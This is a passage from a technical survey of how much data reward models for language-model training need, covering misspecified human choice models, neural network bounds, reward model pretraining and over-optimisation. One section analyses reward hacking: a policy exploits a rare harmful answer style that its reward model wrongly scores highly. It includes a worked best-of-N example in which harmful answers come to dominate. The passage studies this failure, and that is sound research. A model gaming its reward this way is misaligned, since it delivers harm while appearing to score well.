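Bringing this below 5% takes about 880 examples per cluster for ten values and 995 for 100 values. The number per cluster grows only with the logarithm of k, but the total number of examples grows about elevenfold. These figures only illustrate the trend, because for ten values the theorem guarantees a positive probability of success only when each cluster has more than 150,000 examples.

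### A wrong model of how people choose

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices depend only on the difference in reward. Suppose people have a slight bias towards length, so that each extra page adds 0.2 to the difference whatever the quality. If two equally good answers differ by a page, the longer one wins 55% of the time. With more comparisons, the fitted reward converges to the true reward plus 0.2 per page, so unlimited data would not remove the error, even if the model class contains the true reward. The error is small for ordinary answers, but a policy that adds 20 pages gains four points of fitted reward from length alone.

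Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how far a small error in a model of human behaviour can distort the reward a learner infers from demonstrations, that is, from watching what a person does. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more.

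Their negative result applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any data set and any assumed model of human behaviour, the true behaviour can have an arbitrarily small divergence from the model and still lead to a very wrong reward, with a squared error in its parameters of more than half the largest possible value. In the construction, the person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data set. Such narrow differences hardly affect the divergence, but they determine which reward fits the data best. Real biases are unlikely to line up with the data in this way.

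The positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c that measures the curvature. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

so reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the bound on the distance between the inferred and true parameters. Roughly, the condition means that raising a reward parameter cannot make an action less popular and then more popular again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it, but many natural biases satisfy it. In their simulations and in tests with human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward.

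The length bias is consistent with the positive result, because a small bias in choices leads to a small bias in the parameters. But Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards, so accurate parameters do not guarantee good behaviour.

Larger mistakes about how people behave do more harm to the learned reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person deviates from rational choice with learners that always assume the same noisy rationality. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a distant one is too far away to be considered. A learner that assumes the person plans further ahead infers that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one.

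### How many comparisons a deep reward model needs

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of a ReLU network fitted to N comparisons. The paper splits the excess risk into approximation error and estimation error. It calls the estimation error "stochastic error" and bounds it as Girosi does.

If the true reward has smoothness α and d inputs, the best balance gives a squared error of order

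N^(−α/(d+2α))

up to logarithmic factors. This exponent is half the one for regression on returns. With ten inputs and α = 10, halving the squared error takes 8 times as much data instead of 2.8. The slower rate probably reflects the method of proof, since the bound has no matching lower bound.

If people compare poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, the data do not show whether a poem should score higher than a proof, because each choice depends only on the difference in score between the two answers compared. The bound therefore contains a coverage constant, similar to a concentrability coefficient, that measures how well the comparisons link the possible answers.

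What matters in the end is the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest learned score. Clear preferences help here, because a small error in the scores rarely changes which answer comes first. Luo and colleagues assume that the best answer wins with a probability within t of ½ on at most a share t^(η/(1−η)) of prompts, up to a constant. A higher η means clearer preferences. They prove that the regret is at most of order

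(squared error)^(1/(3−2η))

With η near 1, halving the regret takes about 8 times as much data in the example above. At η = 0 their exponent is ⅓, which would mean 512 times as much. A direct argument does better. Let r̂ be the learned reward, ŷ the chosen answer and y* the best one. Since r̂(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*),

r(y*) − r(ŷ) ≤ [r(y*) − r̂(y*)] + [r̂(ŷ) − r(ŷ)]

The average of the right-hand side is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error. The exponent is therefore at least ½ even without an assumption about clarity, and halving the regret takes at most 64 times as much data. The theorem improves on this only when η is above ½.

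Luo and colleagues trained networks on 16,384 simulated comparisons with ten inputs. They varied the width from 4 to 4,096 and the depth from 3 to 13 layers. Regret fell as the networks grew and then rose again, as the bound predicts, although a broad range of sizes gave close to the lowest regret. In another experiment, they made between 10% and 80% of the training comparisons nearly random, and regret increased with the share of these comparisons.

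### Pretraining and scale

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers try to learn most of the reward model from other data. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, describe a method called POLAR that works in two stages:

1. Many different language models answer the same prompts. The reward model sees two answers at a time, and learns to give a higher score when both come from the same language model than when they come from different ones. This stage needs no human labels.
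2. People rank three answers to each prompt. With the best answer as a reference, the reward model learns to score the second-best higher than the worst.

The finished reward model scores an answer by how closely it matches a good reference answer. Dou and colleagues used the reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, which averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training.

| How the reward model learned | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
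|---|---|---|
| Human rankings, no reference answer | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings with a reference answer | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Both stages | 62.6 | 63.2 |

All these reward models started from a pretrained language model, so the last two rows isolate the effect of POLAR's own first stage, which added about two to three points. The network and the rankings were the same, so the improvement probably came from lower estimation or optimisation error.

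Dou and colleagues also trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that the validation loss fell as

L = 0.9 N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the size lowers the loss by 2.9%. This is the loss on telling language models apart, and it does not show how quickly predictions of human preferences improve.

Even accuracy on human preferences can be a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. The models without the first stage were competitive at predicting preferences but gave clearly worse results in training. The 1.8-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of POLAR had similar accuracy, yet the same Llama model scored 52.7 when trained with the smaller version and 56.3 with the larger. Training moves the language model towards answers that may differ from those in the accuracy test.

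More preference data improves reward models on some kinds of judgment more than others. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that larger reward models and more comparisons improved results on objective and adversarial tests. For subjective judgments, it recommends better annotation instead of more data, because people's style preferences affect their ratings.

A reward model can also write down its criteria before judging. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a 235-billion-parameter model examine pairs of answers and identify why people preferred one of them. The model condensed the reasons into a short rubric, such as "the answer must not stop mid-sentence", and the researchers discarded rubrics that led to the wrong choice. An 8-billion-parameter model then learned to write such rubrics, and another model of the same size used them to judge.

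Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.4% without rubrics and 85.8% with them. Training the rubric writer on 1,000 examples gave 85.6%, and training it on 12,000 gave 86.0%. When the judge was trained as well, accuracy rose until about 3,000 examples, then levelled off through the largest test, at 20,000.

The small gain from extra examples suggests that little estimation error remained in this last stage of training. The remaining mistakes could come from noise in the labels, limits of the rubrics or errors by the large model that supplied them. The method also relies on far more data than the 3,000 examples, because all three models had already learned from enormous amounts of text.

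### When a policy exploits the errors

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy, because training pushes the policy toward answers with high scores, including answers that score highly by mistake. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch. In one of their examples, a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests, and the reward model learns from its training data to penalise harmful answers. Harmful answers come in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. If a style is very rare in the data, the reward model can give harmful answers in that style high scores with almost no effect on its average error.

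To see how optimisation exposes such a mistake, suppose the true rewards of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One answer in 1,000 has the rare harmful style and a true reward of −5. The reward model scores ordinary answers correctly but gives the harmful ones a 10, so its average absolute error is only 0.015. Best-of-N sampling then generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

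| Answers generated (N) | Chance of choosing a harmful one | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

The true reward rises at first and then falls while the average score keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimisation. Errors that are independent of the answer's style and normally distributed would reduce the gain from choosing among many answers but never reverse it.

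Fluri and colleagues work out how small the average error has to be to rule out a bad result. Let D(s, a) be the probability of a state and action in the training data, and let L be the largest acceptable regret, on a scale where the worst policy has a regret of 1. An average error below ε, as a fraction of the range of rewards, is enough if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · min D(s, a) · L

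The condition is tight up to a factor of √2. The range of returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards, so ε cannot exceed min D(s, a) · L/√2. If one prompt has a million equally common answers and L = 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007.

For a fixed ε, some problems have no safe data distribution. Suppose there are 100 bad policies, each with a different harmful style. Under any data distribution, at least one of these styles makes up no more than 1% of the data, so a reward model can be wrong about that style and still have a low average error. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for training that penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, although that result requires the data to cover the bad behaviour even more thinly.

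These results show that a harmful reward model with a low average error exists, but not that training will produce one. A network that generalises well may recognise a dangerous answer even when it is written in a rare style. If it doesn't, the mistake can come from either approximation error or estimation error.

### How the gain grows with more comparisons

Developers usually limit over-optimisation by restricting how far the policy may move from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the true reward at first grows as √K and later falls, where K is the KL divergence between the new and the original policy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the number of comparisons, M.

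In their theoretical model, the rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. Whatever method turns the comparisons into a policy, its average gain over the original policy is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The two limits have separate proofs:

- **Divergence.** A standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ makes this as small as possible and gives σ√(2K).
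- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data say nothing about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. The largest of 2pM normal variables exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

A simple design ranks about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. For large M and K, its gain is at least about 71% of the upper bound. The policy should therefore move further from its starting point as data accumulate, with K growing roughly as log(pM).

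Extra data help much less here than in the earlier bounds because of the logarithm. If data are the limit and p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. That is a 37% rise, compared with 40% under the simpler rule √log M. If only one answer in 100 is relevant to a prompt, the ceiling starts at 2.3σ and rises by 84% with the same increase in data.

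Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model compare them in 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each small model chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest average gold reward its choices reached at any number of answers.

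A curve of the form a + b√log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this peak when the labels had no noise, and 95 to 96% when noise reversed about a third of the labels. Curves based on M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest model, log M fitted about as well as √log M, so those results don't show whether the square root is needed. For the two larger models, √log M predicted the noiseless results significantly better than log M did.

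The fit is better evidence for the shape of the formula than for the explanation behind it. In the theory, the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. But the experiment used only new prompts for testing, so the small models could succeed only by generalising from the answers they had seen. The fitted curve also has a free constant a, so the measured gains need not rise by the same 40% as the theoretical ceiling.

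The gold model assigns each answer a single score, and the noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry model by construction. The experiment therefore leaves out disagreement between people and error from a wrong model of how they choose, neither of which more comparisons can remove. Aouad and colleagues propose testing the law on human preferences as a next step.
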